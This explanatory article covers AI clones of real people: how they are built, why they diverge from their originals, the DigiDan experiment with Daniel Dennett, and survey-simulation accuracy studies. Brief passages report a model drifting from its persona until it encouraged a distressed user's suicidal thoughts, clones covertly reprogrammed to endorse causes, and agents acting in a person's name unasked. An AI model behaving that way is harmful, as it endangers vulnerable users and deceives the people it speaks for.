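# AI clones that speak and act for themselves: how far they diverge from the people they imitate, and who answers for it

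## What an AI clone is and how it comes to say something new

An AI clone is an AI system built to answer or act as a particular real person would. Most clones today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A developer adds persona data, which is material from one person's life, such as interviews, survey answers, emails or social media posts. The clone can then talk in that person's manner, and some clones also have the person's voice and face. Influencers offer clones of themselves to their followers, grieving families talk to clones of dead relatives, and social scientists build clones in large numbers to stand in for survey respondents.

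A clone composes new replies, so it can produce sentences that the original person never said. Once someone connects it to an email account or a social media profile, it can also do things the person never asked for. Fidelity is how closely these words and acts match the person's own. It is a separate and harder question whose words and acts they are.

### The definition

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2024) describe AI clones as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people".

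All existing AI clones are partial recreations, meaning that they are designed to copy only some of a person's attributes. For example, a clone may reproduce a philosopher's way of arguing but have no face, or reproduce an actor's face and voice but have no opinions.

"At least semi-autonomous" means that the system acts without a human controlling each step. It doesn't imply that the system is conscious or has goals. The definition excludes recordings, which only play back what someone once said, and avatars that a person controls throughout. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, known for a lifelike robot copy of himself, imagines a society in which people work and study through avatars of this second kind, with the human operator supplying every word remotely. A commercial product described in Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* is a borderline case. The London company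 Synthesia makes an avatar from about three minutes of webcam footage. The customer types the script, and the software fits the avatar's facial expression to the words.

"Real people" excludes invented characters, so an AI Paul McCartney is a clone but an invented AI pop star is not, even if it was made from many singers' recordings.

Computer scientists had reached much the same idea before chatbots became common. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) starts from chess engines that play like one specific human player, and defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that simulates an individual in "new situations". The paper contrasts this with a deepfake, which usually presents a fixed set of behaviours that its maker computed in advance. A clone keeps producing new behaviour, so nobody can inspect everything it will say before releasing it. The paper also distinguishes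 between the person the model imitates, its creator, its operator and whoever interacts with it. Much of the later trouble over responsibility arises because these may be four different parties.

Researchers have not settled on a name for AI clones. "Digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a virtual model of a machine, continuously updated with sensor data. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, object that the label lends these systems the credibility of engineering without its measured fidelity. "AI SIM", short for AI Simulation of an Individual Mind, is a recent alternative from medical ethics. Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen (2026), in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, prefer to place such systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026),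 in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, use "digital duplicates" and "AI simulations" for the same thing. Lawmakers use "digital replica", which has its own statutory definitions.

### How a clone is made

Clone makers begin with a base model, the general language model before anyone adds personal data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, including real people, since continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of him. Developers then train the model further so that by default it replies as one particular character, a helpful AI assistant. A clone maker has to replace the assistant with a different character.

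The simplest way to make an AI clone is to describe the person in the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) gives the wording of one such prompt. The prompt opens by telling the model that it is "simulating this participant", gives the participant's details and up to seven messages the participant has already rated, and asks for a rating of a new one.

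Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, went much further in building a clone of their lead author. He spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography, took a 120-question personality test, and drew up a profile of his writing habits. The team turned the test scores into adjectives and included them in every prompt, along with the autobiography and the profile.

He also had 434,085 private messages spanning ten years, far too many to paste into the prompt, so the team used retrieval. Software split the conversations into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and indexed each chunk by its meaning. Whenever a new message arrived in the chat, the system found the 50 chunks closest in meaning to the conversation so far and added them to the prompt. A typical prompt was about 31,000 tokens long, including 25,000 from old messages, 3,300 from the autobiography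 and 1,500 from the instructions. He had sent only 38.9% of the archived messages, so much of the model's evidence about him was probably other people's writing.

The clone worked fairly well. The team had people who knew the author chat with two hidden partners and pick the one they thought was him. They chose the clone over a friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over his clone in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. The base model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also several generations old.

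Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer trains it further on the person's writing, adjusting its parameters until its predictions are closer to that person's phrasing. Wellyanto and colleagues discuss two studies that disagree about how well this works. IMPersona found fine-tuning better than prompting. The Individual Turing Test found it better at reproducing everyday chat style, but worse than retrieval at reproducing the person's opinions and preferences. If the second result holds generally, a developer can make a clone sound more like someone while its views move further from theirs.

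Voice and video are added last. According to Science News Explores, one model can learn a person's voice and likeness from recordings, while another learns which emotion the face should show for a given sentence. Voice and video don't change the content of a reply, but they may well make a listener more likely to believe it.

### Why an answer always comes out

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. For a reply made of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is a product:

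P(reply | D, C; θ) = P(w₁ | D, C; θ) × P(w₂ | w₁, D, C; θ) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, D, C; θ) × …

Here D is the persona data and instructions in the prompt, C is the conversation so far, and θ is the parameters of the base model, which fine-tuning changes. The probabilities at each step add up to one whatever D contains, so the model always produces some output. It produces "I have no idea" only if the instructions or its training have made those words likely.

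In an invented example, the family of Henrik Moe, a retired ferry captain on a Norwegian island, builds a clone of him from 400 emails and a two-hour interview. These cover boats, weather, his grandchildren and the failings of the local council. A grandson asks the clone whether the island should ban second homes, a subject Moe has never discussed with anyone.

Retrieval first ranks chunks by similarity and returns the top 50, however weak the match, so the prompt fills up with a leaking roof, a complaint about harbour fees and a remark about summer visitors blocking the quay. Suppose the model then gives a probability of 50% to replies that favour a ban, 25% to replies that oppose it, 15% to replies that weigh both sides and 10% to replies in which the clone says it has no view. A reply is drawn according to these probabilities: "Ban them. Half the windows on the north side are dark by September."

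The clipped sentences come from Moe's emails. The dark windows come from general descriptions of islands in the training text. The opinion may come from that single remark about the quay, what older islanders tend to say, or the base model's general leanings. If the model were sampled again, it could give the opposite opinion in the same gruff voice. The grandson can't tell which parts of the reply came from his grandfather.

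Annoni and colleagues use the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who was a keen photographer. Suppose someone asks a Parfit clone for his favourite place to take pictures, and the answer is not in its data. The clone either says it does not know or produces a plausible place from the base model's general knowledge. Even a correct answer might have the wrong source. For instance, the clone might report a love of photography because many people of Parfit's background share it.

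Moe's clone will probably fill the gap with an ordinary answer worded in Moe's style. Some evidence for this comes from *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), which splits each person's survey answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Simulated answers followed the averages fairly well but accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the deviations, depending on the dataset. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that on personality questionnaires, many models stayed close to the population's typical scores or to their own defaults.

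### Where clone and person part company

Missing data are the most obvious source of divergence, and collecting more data only partly fixes this. Transcripts lose tone and gesture, and people who know they are being recorded tend to present a more polished version of themselves. A model can also make false statements even about things its data cover. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) identifies five distortions in clones built from long surveys.

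A clone inherits habits from its base model. Wellyanto and colleagues had to forbid theirs to use bullet points, which few people put in text messages. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured how strong such habits are. They ran a simulated social network in which the same personas rotated among five base models, then tried to identify the model and the persona behind the posts from their wording. They identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, though the second figure is still 14 times chance. The personas consisted only of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts, they belonged to AI agents rather than humans, and the test concerned wording rather than opinion. A persona built from a rich archive might be easier to identify. Still, the result suggests that moving a clone to a new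 base model may change how it talks. Operators will have to move their clones eventually, because developers retire old models, including the one behind the Wellyanto clone, which is already gone.

The conversation partner also influences what the clone says, since everything the partner types becomes part of C. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models over long conversations. Coding questions and other bounded tasks kept the models in their default assistant character. Emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it, and in one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the drift ended with a model encouraging suicidal thoughts. The study tested the assistant character, which developers work hard to reinforce, and did not test clones. But a character based on a few thousand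 words of prompt is presumably no harder to disrupt.

Operators can also change what a clone says. The clone company Delphi offers a "strictness" setting that confines a clone to topics its owner has trained it on, which would have kept Moe's clone from discussing second homes. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin doubts that such controls can be complete, and told Science News Explores that unpredictability is a "deep feature" of these systems. Other adjustments are harder to see. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether it is deceptive to send emails through a clone of oneself that someone has covertly made more polite. In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, Zohny (2025) worries that companies hosting clones of the dead could reprogram them to endorse products or causes that the original person opposed. Such a divergence would be someone's decision, not a technical error.

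Last, people's beliefs and preferences keep changing, which is why Annoni and colleagues call the clone a "frozen snapshot". *AI YOU Town* (2026) therefore treats simulating a real person as a problem of modelling behaviour over time, with each new piece of evidence updating the profile. But if the new evidence includes the clone's own conversations, an early mistake can become part of the record.

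### How words become acts

A language model produces only text, and tools turn that text into actions. The developer gives the model a list of commands and the format for each. When a command appears in the model's output, the surrounding software carries it out. In Roytburg and Ippolito's network, the commands were create_post, create_comment and read_post, and any text the model wrote after create_post appeared on the site. If the developer connects the software to a real mailbox or calendar, the model's commands send emails and accept appointments.

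In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) showed 32 social media users a set of designs for clones that act for their owners. One liked and commented on friends' posts so that its owner seemed active. Another introduced its owner to new contacts, and a third wrote and delivered excuses to turn down invitations. Most of the designs were only sketches, though the team did build working chatbots of six participants, and none of them requires unusual technology. They rely on the same mechanism that produced Moe's opinion on second homes, but here a bad draw could make him miss a dinner with friends.

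Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish "personal" agents, which replicate someone, from "personalized" ones, which serve someone's preferences without imitating them. The distinction is sound for designers, but it matters less to the person receiving a message, since either kind of agent may send it under the same name.

### Three things that "autonomy" can mean

Methuku and Myakala (2025) write in *Digital Doppelgangers* that clones may "generate novel responses, make independent decisions, and even influence human relationships", though these three things can occur separately.

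A novel response answers a question that the persona data don't answer. Any generative clone can produce one, even a clone with no tools.

An unrequested act is something an agent does in a person's name that the person did not specifically ask for. It need not contain anything new. If an agent with access to Moe's mailbox forwarded his complaint about harbour fees to the local newspaper without being asked, every word would be Moe's, but the agent would still have acted without his permission.

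A further step would be for the system to have aims of its own, meaning goals that it pursued across different situations and that neither the original person nor the operator had supplied. Researchers disagree about whether language models have such aims. Marks and colleagues describe two opposed pictures. In one, the model is an alien actor that plays its character for hidden reasons. In the other, it is a simulation engine with no goals, and any goals belong to the character. They leave open which is closer to the truth. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) records a standing objection to finding minds in these systems, that their behaviour is too inconsistent to fit a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Annoni and colleagues go further and deny that the output carries any intention to communicate.

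The dispute does not need to be settled for most practical purposes. Gaps in the data, the random sampling of tokens and a loosely worded instruction are enough to explain why a clone contradicts the person it imitates or writes to a stranger. Concluding that the clone has a will of its own requires additional evidence.

### Faithful to which person?

How far a clone diverges depends on what it is compared with, and there is more than one possible standard. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation" and requires only that the twin behave as a similar person might. That may be enough for market research, where averages matter, but not for someone who wants to know what Henrik Moe thinks.

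Researchers usually compare a clone with the answers the person gave when recorded, because those are the answers they have. But someone who lets a clone handle their correspondence needs it to match them as they are now, and a person's answers can change within weeks. Ahn and colleagues examined a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variation in how individuals departed from the average answer was stable. Much of the remaining 38.8% is probably due to mood and inattention rather than a change of mind, but a clone that reproduced the first round perfectly would still have missed a good deal of the second. For this reason, some studies report normalised accuracy, which divides the clone's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own earlier answers.

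A clone can also be compared with the person on reflection, meaning what they would stand by after thinking it over. Annoni and colleagues suggest a similar test, which is to ask whether people would be willing to endorse their clone's output as their own. They also note its limits, since the dead cannot be asked and living people differ in how strict they are. The standard is attractive to operators too, because it lets them present almost any improvement as the person's better self. For example, a clone that is more patient than its original does not match the person recorded or the person today, but the original may still prefer it.

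Moe's clone favoured a ban on second homes. Moe himself would have had no opinion when the family interviewed him. Suppose he has since sold his late sister's house to a couple from Oslo and now thinks a ban foolish, but would support one if he spent an evening thinking about the island's emptying school. The clone's reply would then misrepresent both what he thought when he was recorded and what he thinks today, but would match, by luck, what he would think on reflection.

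## A language model of Daniel Dennett that answers new philosophical questions

Henrik Moe is invented, but in 2022 researchers put the same ten questions to a real philosopher, Daniel Dennett, and to a clone of him. Dennett, of Tufts University, wrote about consciousness, free will and machine minds for half a century and died in April 2024. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, 2023) describes how the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. GPT-3 is obsolete, and a clone built today would write better, but the experiment still matters because Dennett could answer the questions himself and say what he thought of the clone's answers.

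### The experiment

Dennett gave his permission and wrote a short paragraph in reply to each question, on subjects including God, free will and whether dogs feel pain. The researchers then put the questions to the model, which they called DigiDan. They formatted each prompt as an interview, with the question labeled "Interviewer" and followed by the label "Dennett" with the answer left blank, so that the most likely continuation was an answer in Dennett's voice.

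Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022) explains how the team selected the machine answers. They cut each output off at a full stop once it was about as long as Dennett's own reply. They discarded outputs that were more than five words shorter than his or that contained either label, which removed about a third. They kept the first four remaining answers to each question, regardless of quality. They also standardised the quotation marks and dashes so that nobody could identify the machine by its punctuation. Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut three of the forty answers at the wrong point, but excluding those questions would hardly have changed the results.

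The judges saw Dennett's answer and the four machine answers in random order and picked the one they thought was his. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Judges | Number | Questions each | Average correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 5.1 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 10 | 4.8 | 48% |
| Paid participants from the Prolific platform | 98 | 5 | 1.2 | 24% |

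Schwitzgebel and Strasser had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right. No expert got all ten, and only one got nine. The blog readers scored close to the experts, probably because 57% of them had graduate degrees in philosophy. The Prolific participants had college degrees but mostly didn't know Dennett's work, and the researchers told them only that a well-known philosopher had written one of the answers.

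Correcting for guessing lowers the experts' score. If an expert recognised Dennett's answer for certain on a share k of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, the hit rate would be k + (1 − k)/5. A hit rate of 51% gives a k of about 39%.

The experts' ratings were less favorable to the model. On a five-point scale of how much each answer sounded like Dennett, they gave his own answers 3.5 on average and the model's 2.3, which is close to "a little like what Dennett might say". The model also had an advantage when experts tried to identify Dennett's answer, because it had four attempts at every question and an expert chose wrongly if just one of them seemed more like Dennett than his own answer.

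The team also checked the model's answers for overlap with existing text and found them largely new. Schwitzgebel reported this in a follow-up post, *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022).

### The question that fooled the experts

The hardest question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a human being differs in some important way from a chess computer, to which we ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction.

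Dennett replied that we already have machines that store truths and derive more of them, but that these machines have no beliefs because they can't act on what they store. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked this answer, the number expected by chance. Eleven picked a machine answer with the opposite view, that some robots already have beliefs and that the work of the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks shows how. Another eight picked a machine answer about the internal representations of chess computers. That answer was one of the three that Schwitzgebel had cut wrongly, and it was longer than the rules allowed.

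The experts had good reason to choose as they did. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett became famous for arguing that to have beliefs is simply to be something whose behaviour others can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally. He called this the intentional stance, and he said explicitly that it works on chess computers. He also liked to cite Brooks's robots. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, concludes that the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's writings than Dennett's own. He attributes this to Dennett growing more sceptical about AI late in life. The sceptical writings made up only a small part of the training data, so the clone reproduced an average of several decades of Dennett's views.

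Schwitzgebel mentions in his 2022 post that Dennett wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still held that chess computers are very limited agents, to which we can attribute beliefs about the position of the pieces by taking the intentional stance. So Dennett may have changed his mind less than his joke about babies suggests. If so, the clone's answer didn't match what he wrote in 2022 but was closer to what he would have said after thinking it over.

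One of the blog's readers suggested giving more weight to a philosopher's recent work. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a small body of text can make a model's output strange or unstable. The model did get dates wrong. When it was asked about free will, its answer, written as Dennett, described *Freedom Evolves* as a book he was working on that would come out the following year, though it had been published in 2003.

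### Passing for someone and speaking for them

In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett called most of the machine answers "pretty good" but said a few were nonsense or plainly got his views wrong. He said the best included a few he "would sign on to without further ado".

If only a few were ready to sign, many of the "pretty good" answers presumably needed changes first. The judges' guesses could not have revealed this, because the judges had to decide which answer Dennett had written, not whether he would stand behind the other four. A bland answer may be easy to recognise as the machine's and still say something he accepts. On the free will question, 11 experts chose a machine answer as Dennett's. It said only that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Dennett would probably have agreed, though his real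 answer was livelier. He said that by asking for reasons and weighing them, the questioner was already showing that people have free will.

The opposite case is more troubling. A clone can produce a new argument that sounds like the person but that the person would reject. Another of the free will answers claimed that most people don't want any freedom worth having, because they have no appetite for risk or novelty. This sounds like the start of an essay, but the wording doesn't show whether Dennett would have gone on to defend the claim or attack it.

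Experts can't do much to check the model's answer to a truly new question, because they recognise Dennett's views by comparing an answer with what they remember of his books. When the books don't address the question, experts can judge only by style and general outlook, which fine-tuning is good at reproducing.

The judges also could not ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel insists that the experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner, and he had no doubt that the experts would soon have identified the model in a longer exchange. That was reasonable for GPT-3, but current models sustain a conversation far better, so talking to a clone for longer is now a weaker check.

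A clone could avoid attributing new claims to a person by only quoting them. According to Schwitzgebel, Dennett discussed using DigiDan to find passages in his own work. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma sees a trade-off between fidelity and novelty in all such systems. A clone that is completely faithful to the texts can only find quotations, while one with too much novelty gives random or generic answers. Most users want something in between, such as an answer to a question the philosopher never took up, but the philosopher has not yet endorsed any such answer.

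### Imitating novelists

By 2025 fine-tuned models had become very good at imitating an author's style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and had language models do the same. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared human imitations with machine ones without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

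The expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models were given only a prompt containing 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o, also now superseded, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's prose. Both groups of readers preferred the fine-tuned models' imitations to the human ones.

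The size of the preference is easy to misread. For faithfulness to the author's style, the paper reports an odds ratio of 8.16 among the expert readers, which sounds like a preference of eight to one. The ratio compares the odds of a reader choosing the machine passage with the odds of a reader choosing the human one. If p is the probability that the machine passage wins, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

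An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means a p of about 0.74, so expert readers chose the machine for style in roughly three comparisons out of four. They chose it for overall quality 58% of the time. General readers chose it more often on both counts, 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality.

Fine-tuning a model to imitate an author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, and authors with few books were about as easy to imitate as prolific ones. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. But the evidence about any single author is limited, because readers compared only one passage from each fine-tuned model with three human imitations.

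The experiment also didn't test whether a model can reproduce an author's opinions. The prompt supplied the content of every passage, including what happens and to whom, so the model never had to decide what the author would want to say. It was also compared with other imitators, not with new writing by the author. DigiDan's task was harder because it had to choose a position as well as the words. Looking back, Schwitzgebel thinks it captured Dennett's content better than his style and lacked his wit. The methods of 2025 might well supply the wit, but that would make a mistaken position harder to notice.

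A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), describes how the expert writers reacted when they learned they had preferred the machine's prose. Many of them began to see the value of writing more in the process and intention behind it, and less in the finished text. That view seems right for a clone of a philosopher, even if the writers had a motive to adopt it. Readers want to know what Dennett thought, and they can't learn that from a paragraph he never considered, however well it reads.

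### "Counterfeit people"

Dennett was already worried when the results came out. He told Vice that GPT-3 was "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and that some uses of such systems should be illegal. He went further in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he wanted to outlaw the creation of what he called counterfeit people, meaning AI systems that can pass for humans online.

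Dennett compared making fake people to counterfeiting money, which societies punish harshly because it destroys the trust that trade depends on. AI now lets anyone make fake people, and humans readily treat anything that talks like a person as a person. Those who control the fakes can use them to manipulate everyone else, and people who realise this may stop believing anybody. Dennett argued that democracy could survive neither outcome, because it needs citizens' informed consent.

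In a 2023 Tufts Now interview, *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, Dennett also argued that software will evolve because it copies itself accurately and mutates fast. He said it may come to thrive among humans without serving them, as rats and bedbugs do.

Dennett predicted that confusion would lead to the collapse of civilisation, but he offered little evidence for this. He admitted to being an alarmist and said he would be grateful to anyone who could prove him wrong. The comparison with money is also limited, because a forged banknote is worthless once people know it is forged, whereas a clone can still be useful when everyone knows it is a clone.

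Some critics thought Dennett was contradicting his own philosophy by calling convincing chatbots counterfeits, since on his view a system has beliefs whenever it is useful to attribute beliefs to it. Commenters on Daily Nous answered that a ban on machines posing as humans doesn't depend on whether the machines have beliefs. That seems correct, because a robot with real beliefs would still be committing fraud if it claimed to be Daniel Dennett.

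It is harder to say whether Dennett could consistently have agreed to DigiDan, but he did agree, on strict terms. The researchers promised not to publish any of its text without his consent. Karpus and Strasser (2025) add in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* that no outsiders were to have access to it and that it was not to outlive him. The judges in the experiment knew that four of every five answers came from a machine, so DigiDan was not really being passed off as Dennett.

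But the experiment's label is not part of the text, so anyone can copy the answer about Brooks's robots and post it as Dennett's, and many experts on his work would believe it. Dennett suggested digital watermarks for AI output, but a watermark is difficult to preserve in a single paragraph of plain text. Karpus and Strasser take his essay to imply that digital replicas of people are mere counterfeits, which would seem to include the replica of Dennett himself.

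Dennett's consent to DigiDan was consistent with his argument if the offence is passing a machine off as a person. If making the machine is already an offence, DigiDan is a borderline case, and the limits on its access and lifespan excuse it more than its label does. Dennett apparently saw no conflict. Shortly before his death, he gave Strasser an interview for a conference session in Berlin that featured DigiDan. After he died, the researchers deleted DigiDan, as they had agreed.

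## Two large tests of whether simulations answer as their originals do

DigiDan imitated one man on ten questions. Measuring how well clones do in general takes many people, many questions and a record of each person's own answers. Two teams have run tests on that scale. One reported that its clones predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. The other found an average correlation of only about 0.20 between the clones' answers and the people's. Both results are sound, and they differ mainly because the teams asked different kinds of questions and scored the answers differently.

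### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built clones of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours to an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The interview began with the participant's life story and went on to family, work, health, money, policing and politics. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each on average. To make each clone, the team put the participant's whole transcript into a prompt for GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and instructed it to imitate that person.

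The participants then completed four sets of tasks, and so did their clones. The largest set was 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The others were a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), five economic games played for real money, and five published social science experiments. Two weeks later the participants repeated everything except the interview.

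The repeat allowed the team to calculate normalised accuracy. On the General Social Survey, participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. The clones matched 68.85% of the answers that participants had given the first time. Dividing the clones' rate by the participants' rate gives the study's best-known figure:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

The average participant repeated about 144 of their 177 answers, and the average clone matched about 122. The clones therefore agreed with people on about 69% of the questions, not 85%. Random guessing would have matched 27%. Clones given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a normalised accuracy of 0.71, or about 102 questions, so the two-hour interview added about 20 correct answers.

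A clone can match a person's answers more often than the person does, although researchers often treat people's own consistency as a ceiling on what a clone can achieve. Suppose someone leans towards "yes" on a question and says so 90% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A clone that always said "yes" would match any one answer 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. Because a very good clone could score above 1, a score of 0.85 is somewhat further from the best possible than it looks.

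The clones did less well on the other tasks. Their normalised correlation with the participants was 0.80 on personality but 0.66 in the economic games, where clones given an interview made errors as large as those of clones given only demographic facts. In the experiments, the clones reproduced the four effects that appeared among the participants and, like the participants, did not show the fifth. But they exaggerated the effects, one of which was 0.33 standard deviations among the participants and 2.97 among the clones.

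### A reporter meets his clone

In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, a reporter describes being interviewed by Isabella and meeting his clone a week later on a video call with Joon Sung Park, who led the project. The clone had no face or voice and answered in green text.

The reporter asked the clone about things he had not told Isabella. It correctly said that his family had kept dogs when he was growing up. He had told Isabella that his parents and sister have dogs now and that he went on camping trips in the Colorado mountains as a child, and the model apparently inferred the answer from those details. When he asked for an embarrassing memory, the clone made up a story in which he lost his balance while dancing at a college party and fell onto a table of snacks.

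The same process produced both answers. Park told the reporter that when the facts are missing, the system "will try to make its best guess". This guessing doesn't show up in the General Social Survey, because its questions offer fewer than four possible answers on average. A clone that picks one of them can't invent a party, and a lucky guess looks the same as an informed answer.

Some of the clone's other answers impressed the reporter. When he asked what advice he would give his past self, it replied that he should "embrace uncertainty a bit more", which was close to what he had written in his journal the day before. The advice would also suit almost anyone who had recently gone freelance, as he had. Afterwards, he felt he had met a two-dimensional version of himself.

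The article also says that the clones' survey results were "85 percent identical" to the participants', which is a common misreading of normalised accuracy. About 69% of the answers were identical.

### Nineteen new studies

The second test used people from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions over four sessions, on their background, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and susceptibility to well-known biases. Clones made from these data had seemed accurate on questions held back from the same dataset. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), their accuracy was 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

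For a paper published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, online privacy, luxury goods and political donations. The team preregistered the studies, recording its plans before collecting the data, and listed 164 outcomes to compare. Each clone was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the person's complete record in its prompt.

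The team scored each answer by how far it fell from the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − |clone's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6. If the person answers 5 and the clone answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833, which sounds high for a wrong answer. Even random answers do well on this measure, because two numbers picked at random from the scale are about 2.3 points apart on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.62. The clones' scores therefore mean little without a comparison to the scores of a model given less information.

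| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average error on a 7-point scale | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 1.51 points | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 points | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.60 points | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.23 points | 0.001 |

The difference between the top two accuracies is small enough to be chance. On a 7-point scale, a clone given more than 500 of a person's answers was less than a tenth of a point closer to the person's real answers than a model that knew nothing about the person.

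The last column measures whether the clones put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate how much they feel a lack of control. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other answers 4. Clones that know only their demographics might say 3 for both. Clones with the full data might say 3 and 5. All four of these answers are wrong by one point, so the accuracy is 0.833 in both cases. But the clones with full data have recognised that the second person feels less in control than the first. The correlation compares each answer with the average of its group, which is 3 for the people and 4 for these clones:

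r = [(2 − 3)(3 − 4) + (4 − 3)(5 − 4)] ÷ √{[(2 − 3)² + (4 − 3)²] × [(3 − 4)² + (5 − 4)²]} = 2 ÷ 2 = 1

The clones that said 3 for both have no correlation, because their answers don't vary. Similarly, in the real data on this question, using the full record instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but barely changed the accuracy, which went from 0.892 to 0.907.

That result was exceptionally good. The average correlation over all the outcomes was 0.197, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. If scores follow a normal distribution, predictions that have a correlation of r with the real scores will rank a randomly chosen pair of people correctly with a probability of ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For 0.197 this is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An advertiser with a million customers could use that small improvement, but it is of little use to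 someone who wants a clone to answer in her place.

The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the weak result. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini including Gemini 3 Pro, a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, and Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. The best setup was GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0, so that it nearly always chose the most probable next token. This raised the correlation to 0.232 and the accuracy to 0.752. All of these models are now old, but the newer ones did no better than the older ones.

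The persona data may be a bigger obstacle. Peng and colleagues compared the clones with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that used the same personal data but also learned from other participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 such answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The clones had seen no answers to the new questions but did as well as XGBoost with about 180, which is respectable given the data they had. Five hundred answers about a person are apparently not much help in predicting what that person will say on a new subject.

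### Why 85% and 0.20 don't contradict each other

The Twin-2K-500 clones had a normalised accuracy of about 88% on questions from their own dataset and a correlation of about 0.20 in the new studies.

Part of the explanation is that Park and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person, across questions, while Peng and colleagues calculated one for each question, across people. If people rated the statements "I keep my promises", "I like parties" and "I enjoy frightening children" from 1 to 7, most would answer something like 6, 4 and 1. A clone that gave those three answers for everybody would correlate strongly with almost every individual, because almost everyone ranks the statements in that order. But its answers would not show which of two people likes parties more.

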